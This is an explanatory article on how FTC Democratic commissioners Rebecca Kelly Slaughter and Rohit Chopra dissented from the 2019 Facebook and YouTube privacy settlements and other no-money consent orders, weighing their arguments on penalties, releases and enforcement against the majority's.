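# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Rohit Chopra as Democratic commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission, 2018 to 2021

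## The commission, its settlements and its two Democratic members

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Rohit Chopra held the two Democratic seats on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from May 2018 until October 2021, when Chopra left to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The FTC enforces federal law against deceptive business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The United States had no general privacy law in those years, so policing how Facebook or Google handled people's data also fell mostly to the FTC.

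Republicans held the other three seats until early 2021. Under them, the agency settled a series of cases against well-known companies. Slaughter and Chopra voted against several of those settlements because they thought the terms were too weak to change how the companies behaved. The two are connected by their votes and published statements, though they had no formal arrangement.

### How the commission votes

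The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) gave the agency five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and allowed no more than three of them to come from the same party. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, but one whose term has expired stays on until a successor arrives. Chopra's term ended in September 2019, and he kept voting for two more years. The party limit doesn't require a president to fill the minority's seats. By late 2025, the commission had shrunk to two members, both Republicans, according to the law firm Steptoe in *And Then There Were Two*.

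The commission can act only if a majority of the members taking part agree. The FTC kept this requirement in *Quorums* (2005) when it redefined a quorum as a majority of the members sitting and not recused. When all five commissioners vote, three decide the outcome and two can't block it. Dissenting commissioners may publish their reasons, but those reasons aren't binding. The company must obey the order the majority approved, and a court enforcing that order applies its terms.

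In *‘When I was there’*, Marx and Weingarten (2025) asked former FTC officials, in effect, why commissioners bother to dissent. Mary Azcuenaga, a political independent who sat on the commission from 1984 to 1998, thought that once a colleague writes separately, everyone else has to deal with whatever is useful in the text, even if they dislike it. William Kovacic, a Republican former chairman, agreed that dissent keeps the agency honest. But he said that some dissenters write for outside audiences instead of their colleagues, and that personal attacks on the majority can make the agency easier to challenge. Chris Mufarrige, who became head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2025, was more skeptical. He said that majorities often vote as a block and that the minority has a hard time changing the result.

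Commissioners in the minority do sometimes force a compromise. The Republicans did so in 2024 on new merger filing rules, as Koenig (2024) reported in *7 Months, 11 Dissents*. A minority can also become the majority. Andrew Ferguson, one of those Republicans, wrote more than 400 pages of dissents and then became chairman.

### Section 5 and civil penalties

Most of the privacy cases in this dispute rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

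When the commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and thinks a case would serve the public interest, it can issue a complaint. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative law judge, then the full commission, then a federal court of appeals. If it loses at every stage, it faces an order to stop but no fine. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026) point out that under the 1914 design, businesses could effectively violate such an order without penalty.

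Congress has added civil penalties since then, but most apply to a company's second violation. The FTC can seek a penalty from a company that breaks an order already binding on it, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or engages in a practice it knew the commission had condemned in a litigated case against someone else. A few statutes also count as rules. One is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13, and which allowed the FTC to fine YouTube in 2019 without an earlier order. But a company that lies to adults about their privacy for the first time usually fits none of these categories.

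The FTC can pursue refunds, as distinct from penalties. To get them after an administrative order, it has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Until April 2021 it could also sue for money directly under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Refunds also don't suit a free service well, since its users paid no money that a company could return.

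A consent order is a settlement in which the company accepts binding terms without a trial and gives up its right to judicial review. The commission publishes the proposed terms for public comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make them final. Once the order is final, the company can face a financial penalty for each violation. The Act sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts for inflation (it was $16,000 in 2012), and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. At the 2012 rate, a single breach lasting a year could cost up to $5.84 million.

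A first settlement without money is therefore mostly a threat of future punishment. That threat can be valuable if the FTC checks on the company and punishes it for violating the settlement. Otherwise, the company has lost very little by deceiving people the first time. Much of the later disagreement between the two Democrats and the majority was about whether the FTC actually did this checking and punishing.

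The FTC also cannot use a settlement with one company to seek penalties from competitors that knowingly copy the condemned practice, because Congress excluded consent orders from the provision that allows them. Villafranco and deLorimier find that the agency has increasingly resolved its disputes by consent over the past twenty or thirty years, which means it has increasingly done without those penalties.

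### Rule 2.32 and Facebook's 2012 order

A company can sign a consent order with the FTC without admitting that it broke the law. Rule 2.32, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Agreement* (2022), requires the company either to admit the findings proposed by the FTC's staff or to admit only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and waive any findings about the rest. The company may also state that it is signing only to settle and does not admit a violation, which makes the agreement a no-admission settlement. Companies value this clause partly because anyone suing them privately over the same conduct could use an admission against them.

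Objections to this arrangement are older than Slaughter's and Chopra's time at the FTC, and the best-known early one came from a Republican. In 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had told people they could keep their information private and had then repeatedly let it become public. The settlement, which the commission made final on August 10, 2012, required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, to run a comprehensive privacy program and to hire independent auditors every two years for twenty years. Facebook also had to cut off outsiders' access to a user's information within thirty days of the user deleting it, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement*. Facebook paid nothing, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012).

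Chairman Jon Leibowitz, Edith Ramirez and Julie Brill, all Democrats, approved the order. Of the two Republicans, J. Thomas Rosch voted no and Maureen Ohlhausen did not take part.

Facebook had gone a step further than declining to admit anything. In the agreement it "expressly denies" the charges. Rosch (2012), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, argued that the FTC's rules do not provide for such a denial, and then made a more ambitious argument from the statute. The commission may accept a settlement only if it has reason to believe the company broke the law and if the settlement serves the public interest. Rosch took the "reason to believe" test to be there to make commissioners face the probability that the company really did it. If they then let the company say in the same document that it didn't, Rosch could not see how they had met either condition. Rosch also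 worried about precedent, telling The New York Times, in a remark that IAPP repeated in *FTC Finalizes FB Settlement, Reconsiders Liability Denials* (2012), "We're inviting denials of liability in every case in the future." (The invitation was not new. A privacy lawyer told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the FTC had been accepting such denials already.)

In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the majority replied that its reason to believe came from the evidence its staff had gathered, and that nothing Facebook wrote in a settlement could weaken that evidence. This seems right as a reading of the statute. Rule 2.32 does not mention denials, so Rosch's reading of it is possible but not required. Rosch's better point was about what the public would think, and the majority conceded it. It commended Rosch for raising the issue, announced that express denials would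 be "strongly disfavored" from then on, and promised to consider the formula Rosch had borrowed from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which a company "neither admits nor denies" the charges.

By March 2013 the FTC was requiring that wording in advertising cases, according to a report by E. J. Schultz that the blogger Dissent (2013) excerpted in *Not So Settled*. So a lone dissenter lost the vote but changed the agency's practice within about seven months. The change was small, since the FTC went on settling without admissions. Ohlhausen defended such settlements in an October 2012 interview, quoted by the blogger Brian Wolfman, on the ground that the agency's role is to stop harm in the market. The 2022 text of Rule 2.32 still has the old language, last amended in 1999.

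In May 2026 the SEC dropped the policy Rosch had used as a model, under which it had refused since 1972 to settle with anyone who denied its charges. In *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency said it knew of no case in which it had tried to reopen a settlement because a defendant broke the promise not to deny the charges. This is fairly strong evidence that a ban on denials does little for enforcement, whatever it does for appearances.

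Rosch's second objection, which got less attention, was that the order might not cover deception by the outside apps that ran on Facebook. One newspaper app offered users a setting called "only me" but still showed their reading habits to other people using the app. The majority answered that the order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its users' privacy in any manner, including how much apps could see. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated this order (FTC, 2019).

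### Slaughter and Chopra

The two Democrats took office on May 2, 2018, along with the Republican Noah Phillips and a day after the new chairman, Joseph Simons. Bartz (2018), in *Three members of U.S. Federal Trade Commission sworn in*, reported that the commission was at full strength for the first time since mid-2015. Ohlhausen still held the fifth seat and was due to leave by September. Christine Wilson, whom the Senate had already confirmed, then joined Simons and Phillips to complete the Republican majority that the two Democrats would vote against over the next two years.

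Slaughter, a Yale-trained lawyer, had worked for Senator Charles Schumer of New York since 2009, according to *Trump Nominates Schumer Counsel as FTC Commissioner*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. As his chief counsel, she advised on competition, telecoms, privacy and consumer protection. Schumer, by then the Democratic leader, recommended her for the seat, Tewari reported in the Yale Daily News, and President Trump nominated her. When she was asked as a nominee about the FTC's main challenges, the first she listed was the need for enforcement to keep pace with new technology, especially in privacy and data security, according to the National Law Review's *Tabula Rasa*. She stayed at the FTC until Trump removed her on March 18, 2025, and the dispute over her removal led to the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removing commissioners.

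Chopra came from an enforcement agency and is not a lawyer. After studying at Harvard, earning a business degree at Wharton and working at the consultancy McKinsey, he helped launch the CFPB, the regulator Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, and became its first student loan ombudsman. The FTC credits his work there with helping to win hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds for borrowers. He then advised the Secretary of Education and joined the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group. The Senate confirmed him unanimously (Consumer Federation of America, *Senate Confirms CFA's Rohit Chopra to Serve as Federal Trade Commissioner*, 2018). His FTC biography mentions his efforts to end the agency's reliance on "no-money, no-fault settlements", a phrase that fairly describes the 2012 Facebook order.

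Their later differences may partly reflect these careers, Chopra's in counting refunds and Slaughter's in drafting law. In 2018, observers weren't sure the two would vote together. The trade newsletter FTCWatch ran an early article under the headline *Bipartisan votes on looming FTC cases may rest with Slaughter*.

### The dissents they shared

The table lists the main matters on which Slaughter and Chopra both dissented, with the dates the FTC announced its decisions. "Joint" means one text that both signed or joined.

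| Matter | Date | Vote | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (violation of the 2012 order) | July 24, 2019 | 3–2 | Separate |
| YouTube (children's data) | September 4, 2019 | 3–2 | Separate |
| Sunday Riley (fake product reviews) | October 21, 2019 | 3–2 | Joint |
| Zoom (security claims) | November 9, 2020 | 3–2 | Separate |
| Commentary on vertical mergers | December 22, 2020 | 3–2 | Joint |

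The Facebook vote split along party lines, as did the others, the Washington Examiner reported in *FTC slaps Facebook with $5B fine over privacy missteps*. Slaughter and Chopra were less independent of each other than their separate dissents can suggest. In the Zoom case, the FTC alleged that the videoconferencing company had overstated its encryption and secretly installed software on Mac computers, but it settled without requiring any payment. Slaughter and Chopra each wrote a dissent, but both endorsed the same seven recommendations for reforming FTC enforcement, including more direct help for customers and a greater willingness to go to court, according to the law firm Kelley Drye in *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC’s Data Security Charges*.

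The last row concerns mergers, not privacy. The commentary was the agency's account of how it handles vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its distributor. Chopra and Slaughter opposed the commentary in *Joint Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*. They also wrote a joint statement about a gas pipeline deal involving DTE Energy, but did not label it a dissent.

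Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the two voted alike. Even a high figure would not show that they agreed on contested cases, because FTC commissioners have traditionally agreed on nearly everything. Azcuenaga put the share of unanimous decisions in her time at about 98 percent.

Slaughter and Chopra also did not always join the same statements. According to the FTC's list of commissioners' statements, Chopra wrote alone about Truly Organic, a cosmetics company. In *Your Therapy Source*, a case about an alleged agreement to hold down therapists' pay, Slaughter signed a statement with the Republicans Simons and Phillips, and Chopra did not. Not signing a statement isn't the same as voting against the action, so this is evidence that the two differed in their reasoning, but perhaps in nothing more.

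## The case against the Facebook settlement and settlements without admissions

On July 24, 2019, the Justice Department sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf and filed a settlement the same day. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, the largest civil penalty in the FTC's history, and to accept a twenty-year order replacing the one from 2012.

The complaint alleged that Facebook had started breaking the 2012 order almost immediately, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) noted when it reviewed the deal. Facebook didn't warn people who limited their posts to friends that developers of apps their friends used could also see those posts. Facebook promised in 2014 to end this access, but some developers kept it until June 2018. One app developer used such access to harvest data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and news reports about this in March 2018 led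 the FTC to open its investigation. The complaint also alleged that Facebook was more lenient with developers who broke its rules if they brought in revenue, and that it used phone numbers people had provided for account security to target advertising.

The new order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of new products, set up a privacy committee on its board and submit to an outside assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify compliance every quarter. Simons, Phillips and Wilson thought these terms were more than the FTC could have won in court, but Chopra and Slaughter, dissenting separately, thought they would do little to change how Facebook used data.

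### Paperwork and limits on data

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) starts with how Facebook makes money. Its behavioral advertising uses records of what people have done online to choose the ads they see. The more Facebook knows about someone, the more it can charge for reaching them, so it always has a reason to collect more. Chopra thought this incentive had caused the violations and that the new order did not change it.

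Under the order, if a new product poses a "material risk" to privacy, Facebook must write down what data it will collect, how it will tell users, whether it will ask for their consent, what the risks are and which safeguards it decided against. It can then go ahead with the product. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them. The assessor has to judge whether the privacy program is effective, but the order sets no benchmark for that.

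Chopra tested the order against Facebook's plan to connect Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, and concluded that the order would not prevent it. Facebook began connecting Instagram and Messenger chats in September 2020, five months after the order took effect. Chopra had therefore read the order correctly, but this doesn't show that the connection harmed anyone. He conceded in a footnote that the order contains some real restrictions. For example, Facebook must get consent for some uses of facial recognition and can't advertise using phone numbers that users gave for security.

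Slaughter was more specific about what would have changed her vote. She wrote in her dissent that she might have backed an order that put real limits on what data Facebook collected and shared, and that let the public see how Facebook used the data and whether it was following the order. *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that opposed the deal, reproduces the passage. She agreed that the order was exceptional but thought the facts and the defendant were too (Kelley Drye, 2019). Better paperwork would not have met her demand for transparency, because users still can't see whether Facebook is keeping its promises when the assessor's reports go only to the government and Facebook's board.

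The majority's best answer was about legal authority. Wilson (2019), *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, describes the order's terms as "speed bumps" that stop Zuckerberg from deciding alone how Facebook handles data. Wilson shared some of the concern about data collection, but she argued that relief had to fit the violations in the complaint and that Congress should decide what data companies may collect. The FTC can impose fencing-in relief, meaning terms that go beyond what the law already requires, but it has to connect them to the violation. It had accused Facebook of deceiving people about their data, and a court might have rejected a general cap on collection as the remedy.

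Chopra proposed a way to avoid the courts, at least at first. Commission Rule 3.72(b) lets the FTC reopen an existing order, hold a hearing and impose new terms itself, subject to appeal. The FTC tried this in May 2023, and Slaughter voted in favor. It alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the new order and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids. It proposed to bar the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from data about users under 18, and to stop it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program complied. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat who also voted to begin the proceeding, doubted that the ban on using minors' data was closely enough connected to the violations. Wilson had made much the same point in 2019.

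Meta fought the proposal before the commission and in court. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the proceeding, saying that Meta wanted the court to treat controlling Supreme Court precedents as "obsolete." Meta's lawyer argued at a hearing that the 2012 order had included an agreement to later modification and that its replacement did not (FTC transcript, 2024). In January 2025, the commission issued a decision on its power to modify the order, according to the timeline in the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc., a corporation* (2025). It does not appear to have adopted the changes since.

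This supports the majority's warning about delay, because Chopra's approach produced about twenty months of argument and no new limits. But Meta's argument depended on the wording of the settlement Chopra had opposed. In 2019 the FTC still had the 2012 order, which contained the clause on modification. If Meta was right, the FTC gave up the power it later needed when it agreed to the settlement.

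### The size of the penalty

Chopra's second argument was that a penalty should exceed what a company gained by breaking the law, because otherwise the company breaks even or comes out ahead. The FTC had a precedent in its 2012 case against Google, which had broken an earlier order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google paid $22.5 million, and the FTC put its gains at no more than $4 million, so the penalty was at least 5.6 times the gains. Chopra wrote that the majority cited no estimate of Facebook's gains.

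At Google's ratio, in which the penalty was 5.6 times the gains, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to gains of about $0.9 billion. Neither Chopra nor the FTC offered that figure as an estimate. It equals about 1.6 percent of Facebook's revenue for 2018 alone, and the alleged violations went on for years, so Facebook plausibly gained more. Chopra thought the gains were probably well above $5 billion, in which case the same ratio would call for a penalty above $28 billion, more than Facebook's after-tax profit for 2018. But he had no calculation to support his view of the gains. The Google comparison shows that the majority had not justified its penalty by the FTC's own earlier method. It doesn't show what the right penalty was, and one precedent doesn't oblige courts to use that method.

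To justify the penalty, the Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) counts each of about 900 million views of a Facebook page with an allegedly deceptive statement as one violation, which makes the penalty $5.56 per violation. The satellite television company Dish Network had paid $2.54 per violation after a trial, and the publisher Reader's Digest had paid about ten cents.

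These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a violation. At the 2019 maximum of $42,530 each, 900 million violations would allow a penalty of about $38 trillion, which no court would impose. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented Facebook, put the maximum at about $104 million in a paper, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Questions Why Facebook May Have Overpaid in Data Privacy Settlement* (2021). That is roughly 2,400 violations, or close to one for every day the 2012 order had been in force. Facebook had an obvious interest in a low count, but a court could have used a method much closer to Facebook's than to the FTC's. The previous record FTC civil penalty was $168 million, in the Dish case.

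The majority was probably right about the size of the penalty. Simons, Phillips and Wilson said it "far exceeds what the Commission could expect to receive" after years of litigation, as Law & Crime (2019) quoted them, and the district court saw no reason to doubt this. Critics replied that Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked, which MIT Technology Review (2019) offered as a reason to read Slaughter's dissent. The rise is weak evidence that the penalty was too small. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that the matter was ending.

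### The release and Facebook's executives

A release is the part of a settlement in which the government gives up claims. Chopra could not find another FTC order with a release as broad as Facebook's, "certainly not one against a repeat offender." The release covered every violation of the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, whether or not the FTC knew of it. It also covered the consumer protection claims under Section 5 that the FTC knew of, which could include violations of COPPA, the children's privacy law. Facebook's officers and directors got the same protection as the company.

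The FTC could still sue over deceptive practices it hadn't known about, so some critics overstated the settlement when they described it as immunity for everything Facebook had done. But for those practices, the FTC gave up claims that Facebook had violated an order, which could have brought fines. It kept only claims under Section 5, where a first violation usually brings no fine.

The government told the court that it had investigated extensively and knew of no other violations that it could pursue. Chopra answered that the investigation had not gone far enough for anyone to be sure. Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files, and the majority did not cite any sworn testimony from Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg or any other executive. Chopra objected to releasing individuals before examining what they had done, though he did not oppose all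 such releases. The FTC routinely questioned and charged the heads of small companies, and in the same affair it charged the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica.

James Kohm, who helped run the FTC's enforcement division, was later asked why the agency had not deposed Zuckerberg. His answers indicated that Facebook would pay more and accept stronger protections if Zuckerberg did not have to testify, according to PubKGroup's summary of an article by David Dayen in The American Prospect. Testimony under oath could have exposed Zuckerberg to other lawsuits. If Kohm was right, the majority got a larger payment partly by agreeing not to question Zuckerberg under oath, which was what Chopra objected to most. The penalty then looks like a better bargain, but a less reliable measure of what Facebook had done wrong.

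Facebook's shareholders similarly suspected that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg, and they raised the question when they sued its directors in Delaware for failing to oversee compliance with the 2012 order. At the trial in July 2025, former director Jeffrey Zients testified that settling had been "better than the alternative," as Fortune (2025) reported. Asked whether the board had considered making Zuckerberg a party to the settlement, Zients said that Zuckerberg was "essential" to running the company and that there was no indication he had done anything wrong.

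The case settled before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Witness Directory's *Expert Witness Described Facebook's Privacy Disclosures as Misleading in Meta Privacy Trial* (2025), so there was no verdict on whether the directors had failed in their duties or whether Facebook had paid extra to protect him. In 2019, the FTC's majority had cited no sworn testimony about the board's reasoning. Shareholders did obtain such testimony at the trial six years later.

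### Whether the FTC should have gone to court

Slaughter wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She doubted that the settlement would deter Facebook or persuade other companies that violating an order was not worth the risk. A trial would also have put the evidence before the public. NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019) quotes her as wanting the agency to "fight for the right outcome in a public court of law." Chopra wanted to continue the investigation first, but he believed the FTC already had enough evidence to go to trial if Facebook refused to cooperate.

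Simons told reporters that litigation would have brought "much less relief, much later," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law*. In the Dish Network case, for example, the government sued in 2009 and won its penalty in 2017. During litigation, Facebook would have stayed under the 2012 order, which had not worked. Chopra accepted that a trial was risky but pointed out that Facebook faced risks too, and argued that the FTC should use them to bargain for more.

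Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that he might well have chosen different remedies after a trial. But he had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, while deferring to the government's judgment about how to enforce the law, and he found that it cleared this "modest bar." His approval means that the majority acted within its discretion, but it is much weaker evidence that Chopra and Slaughter were wrong about policy. They dissented again a few days later, when the FTC (2020) put the new terms into force.

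The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* further weakened the case for a trial. Chopra had relied partly on Section 13(b), which the agency used without help from the Justice Department to make companies give up unlawful gains. The Court held unanimously that this section does not authorize courts to award money. A suit against Facebook filed in 2019 would probably still have been under way, and the FTC would have lost this claim. The Justice Department could still have sought civil penalties and "further equitable relief" under Section 5(l), which covers violations of existing orders. *AMG* was a bigger problem for cases against companies that were not already under an order.

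### Sunday Riley, Zoom and admissions

Chopra's Facebook dissent mentions the lack of an admission only in one sentence and a passing clause, both in the discussion of the release. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges, the formula Rosch had wanted in 2012 in place of an outright denial. Facebook did agree that the government could treat the allegations as true in any suit to collect the penalty. Judge Kelly saw nothing unfair in the lack of an admission, which is common in settlements.

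The lack of an admission mattered much more in the case of Sunday Riley, a skincare company. In October 2019 the FTC alleged that the company and its founder, also named Sunday Riley, had spent almost two years posting fake reviews of their products on the website of the retailer Sephora. The FTC said that employees wrote the reviews under false identities and that Riley had told them to do it. The settlement barred them from doing it again. They paid nothing and admitted nothing, and the FTC did not require them to notify customers. Chopra, joined by Slaughter, objected to this as a "no-money, no-fault" order, and the two objected again when the commission made it final in 2020.

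The problem with the Sunday Riley settlement was that it included neither a large penalty nor an admission of wrongdoing. A large penalty gives a company some reason to behave, whatever it admits, and an admission may expose it to private lawsuits even if it pays the FTC nothing. With neither in the settlement, a competitor could conclude that fake reviews were worth trying until the FTC noticed. This argument is stronger than Rosch's complaint about Facebook's denial because it concerns how the order would affect other companies' decisions.

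The best defense of such orders is that their effects accumulate. Other companies learn from each one what the FTC considers illegal, and the company that signed it can be fined if it reoffends. The FTC can also bring more cases if it doesn't fight every one to the end. Facebook is the majority's best example, since there would have been no $5 billion penalty in 2019 without the 2012 settlement, which carried no fine. It is also the other side's best example, because Facebook, according to the government, started violating the 2012 order within months of signing it.

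The two Democrats differed in their objections to the Zoom settlement of November 2020. The order required Zoom to set up a security program but not to help its customers. Slaughter's main complaint was that it dealt with security and neglected privacy. She wanted a program that would make Zoom consider how its products exposed people's information, even without a security breach. Chopra put more weight on money and on help for customers, especially small businesses that had chosen Zoom because of its promises. The difference was one of emphasis, since Slaughter also wanted some recourse for customers. But changing how Zoom designed its products and compensating its customers would have required separate remedies.

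The majority could reply that the order protected people immediately, when many of them depended on Zoom for work and school during the pandemic. It could also doubt that the FTC would get money by suing. A federal appeals court had rejected the agency's use of Section 13(b) to obtain money in August 2019, before the Sunday Riley settlement, and the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *AMG* four months before the Zoom settlement. The Court ruled soon after the Zoom order took effect in early 2021. The FTC could still seek refunds through a slower administrative case, but it had lost much of its power to threaten a first-time offender with a quick demand for money.

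That makes the majority's caution about litigation look sensible. It also means that the threat of a large court award can't make up for the weak terms of settlements like these. Wilson herself had asked Congress in 2019 to let the FTC fine companies for a first privacy violation. For fake reviews, the FTC eventually fixed the problem with a rule that allows civil penalties for a first knowing violation. All five commissioners approved the rule in 2024, but it does not cover claims like Zoom's about encryption.

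## YouTube, facial recognition and algorithms

On September 4, 2019, six weeks after the Facebook settlement, the FTC and the New York attorney general settled with Google and its subsidiary YouTube for $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC. According to the complaint, YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels, without parental consent, to show them behavioral advertising. COPPA makes a general-audience site liable for this only if it has "actual knowledge" that a channel is directed to children. The evidence that YouTube knew was strong. Google had marketed YouTube as "today's leader in reaching children age 6–11," and YouTube had rated millions of videos as suitable for ages 0 to 7 while running behavioral ads on them.

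No commissioner disputed the charge. Slaughter and Chopra both voted against the settlement, but for different reasons, and adding one more term to the order could have resolved only Slaughter's objection.

### Who checks the labels

Under the order, everyone who uploads a video to YouTube has to say whether it is directed to children. If they say yes, YouTube can't track the viewers or show them behavioral ads. Slaughter (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, called this impressive, and she expected YouTube to comply and many large channels to label their videos honestly. But she objected that the order didn't require YouTube to check the labels.

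The problem comes from how YouTube shares its advertising revenue. Once a channel has enough viewers, its owner can let YouTube sell ads on it. YouTube keeps 45 percent of the revenue and the owner gets the rest. Behavioral ads bring in more than contextual ads, which depend only on the video or channel, and YouTube warned owners that turning off behavioral ads could "significantly reduce your channel's revenue." In a hypothetical example, if a video earns $100 with behavioral ads and $60 without them, an honest label costs the owner $22 and YouTube $18.

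Slaughter thought companies like Mattel and Hasbro would accept that loss, since they make most of their money from toys and would be easy for the FTC to catch. A small channel that depends on advertising might well lie, especially if it was outside the United States. YouTube had more than 23 million channels and would lose money each time it corrected a false label. If the FTC later accused it of knowing that a video was for children, YouTube could point to the label in its defense. Slaughter compared the order to a fence with only three sides and to a moat protecting YouTube.

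Slaughter wanted the order to include a "technological backstop" that would find mislabeled children's videos and turn off behavioral ads on them. YouTube already had software that sorted videos by age group. She didn't expect such software to catch everything, and she thought large-scale human review could also work. COPPA doesn't require a backstop, but YouTube had agreed to labels that COPPA doesn't require either. As fencing-in relief, her proposal was easier to defend than a general cap on Facebook's data collection, because it addressed the tracking of children alleged in the complaint.

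Simons and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson*, agreed that channel owners might not have an incentive to label honestly, but called a backstop filter an "empty gesture." They argued that Google could technically comply by building a half-hearted filter, which would give the public "a false sense of security." The filter would also catch some videos that weren't for children and limit them until someone fixed the mistake. They also argued that if Google could use the labels to avoid responsibility, it could use a filter the same way.

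Slaughter answered that a backstop's value would depend on how well the FTC drafted it and how seriously YouTube carried it out. Her answer is fair, because the same is true of any order requiring a company to run a program, including the privacy program the majority had just accepted from Facebook.

Simons and Wilson had a more practical alternative in which the FTC would do the checking. They promised a sweep of YouTube channels once the order took effect. For foreign channels, the FTC could send a warning letter and copy it to YouTube, which would help prove that YouTube knew about the video. This could work for any channel the FTC found, but Slaughter counted only 31 COPPA cases in the FTC's history, and people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Only YouTube could check at that scale. As Slaughter admitted, it is hard to say whether a court would have ordered YouTube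 to do so, because the FTC had never litigated a COPPA case.

### The penalty, the executives and small firms

Chopra agreed with Slaughter about the labels and added that they might let Google blame channel owners for violations it already knew about. He also thought that Google, which the FTC was sanctioning over privacy for the third time since 2011, would come out of the settlement with a profit.

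Chopra estimated Google's gains by starting with revenue from behavioral ads, extending it over the full period of the violations and allowing for growth. The public version of his dissent redacts the figures but not their units, which show gains in the millions and, after he applied a multiple like the one in Google's 2012 case, a penalty in the billions. Simons and Wilson wrote in their reply that Chopra's calculations put the gains in the "hundreds of millions", so his estimate was probably well above $170 million.

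Simons and Wilson agreed that a penalty should exceed a company's gains and said this one did, but they didn't publish a figure. They counted only the channels that Google actually knew were directed to children, and pointed out that the FTC would have to prove this knowledge for each channel in court. They also thought Chopra had ignored the cost of the labeling system, which no other platform had to build. A disagreement about which channels to count could explain much of the gap between the two estimates, but nobody outside the FTC can check this without the numbers.

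Slaughter wrote in a footnote that she generally agreed with Chopra about penalties and would leave the details to him. She added that the FTC should set a penalty by applying the factors in the statute to the case at hand, not by comparing it with past awards. This was a good reply to the majority, which had stressed that the settlement was almost 30 times the previous COPPA record. Applied strictly, the same principle also weakens Chopra's use of the multiple from the 2012 Google case.

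Phillips (2019), the third Republican, thought the debate left out the harm to children. His *Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* argued that children would see ads either way, and that the only harm was in seeing ads based on tracking. He wanted penalties to reflect that harm. Chopra replied that harm matters when the FTC is deciding on relief for victims, but that the purpose of a civil penalty is to deter. Phillips also predicted that channels would make fewer and worse videos for children, since those videos would now earn less. Slaughter reasoned from the same incentive, but feared that channels would mislabel their children's videos.

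Chopra also complained of unequal treatment. He could not tell whether Susan Wojcicki, who ran YouTube, or Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, had known about the violations, because the FTC had not established what they did. A few months earlier, the government had named several executives of a small company in a COPPA settlement. Simons and Wilson did not respond to this comparison, but they said they would not "gamble the protection of children" on a lawsuit. Chopra respected that, but he thought the FTC had weakened its position by opening negotiations with too low a demand.

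### Disney and the labels

In September 2025, the FTC announced a $10 million settlement with Disney over false labels on YouTube. Citing the complaint, The Record reported that Disney had uploaded tens of thousands of videos to more than 1,250 channels since 2020, and that the videos on about three dozen of those channels drew 1.2 billion US views in three months of 2020. YouTube lets an owner label a whole channel, and each new video gets that label unless the owner changes it. Disney labeled its channels this way, and the FTC alleged that it put many children's videos, including material from *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and *Coco*, on channels labeled "not made for kids." Children who watched these videos could get targeted ads, and Disney received part of the ad revenue.

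The Disney case supports Slaughter's prediction that there would be false labels, but she had expected large, well-known companies to be honest because they had the most to fear from the FTC. At first, Disney's mistake also looks more like carelessness than the deliberate cheating she described. In mid-2020, YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos. According to the complaint, Disney still didn't change its policy, so carelessness is a much weaker excuse for false labels after that.

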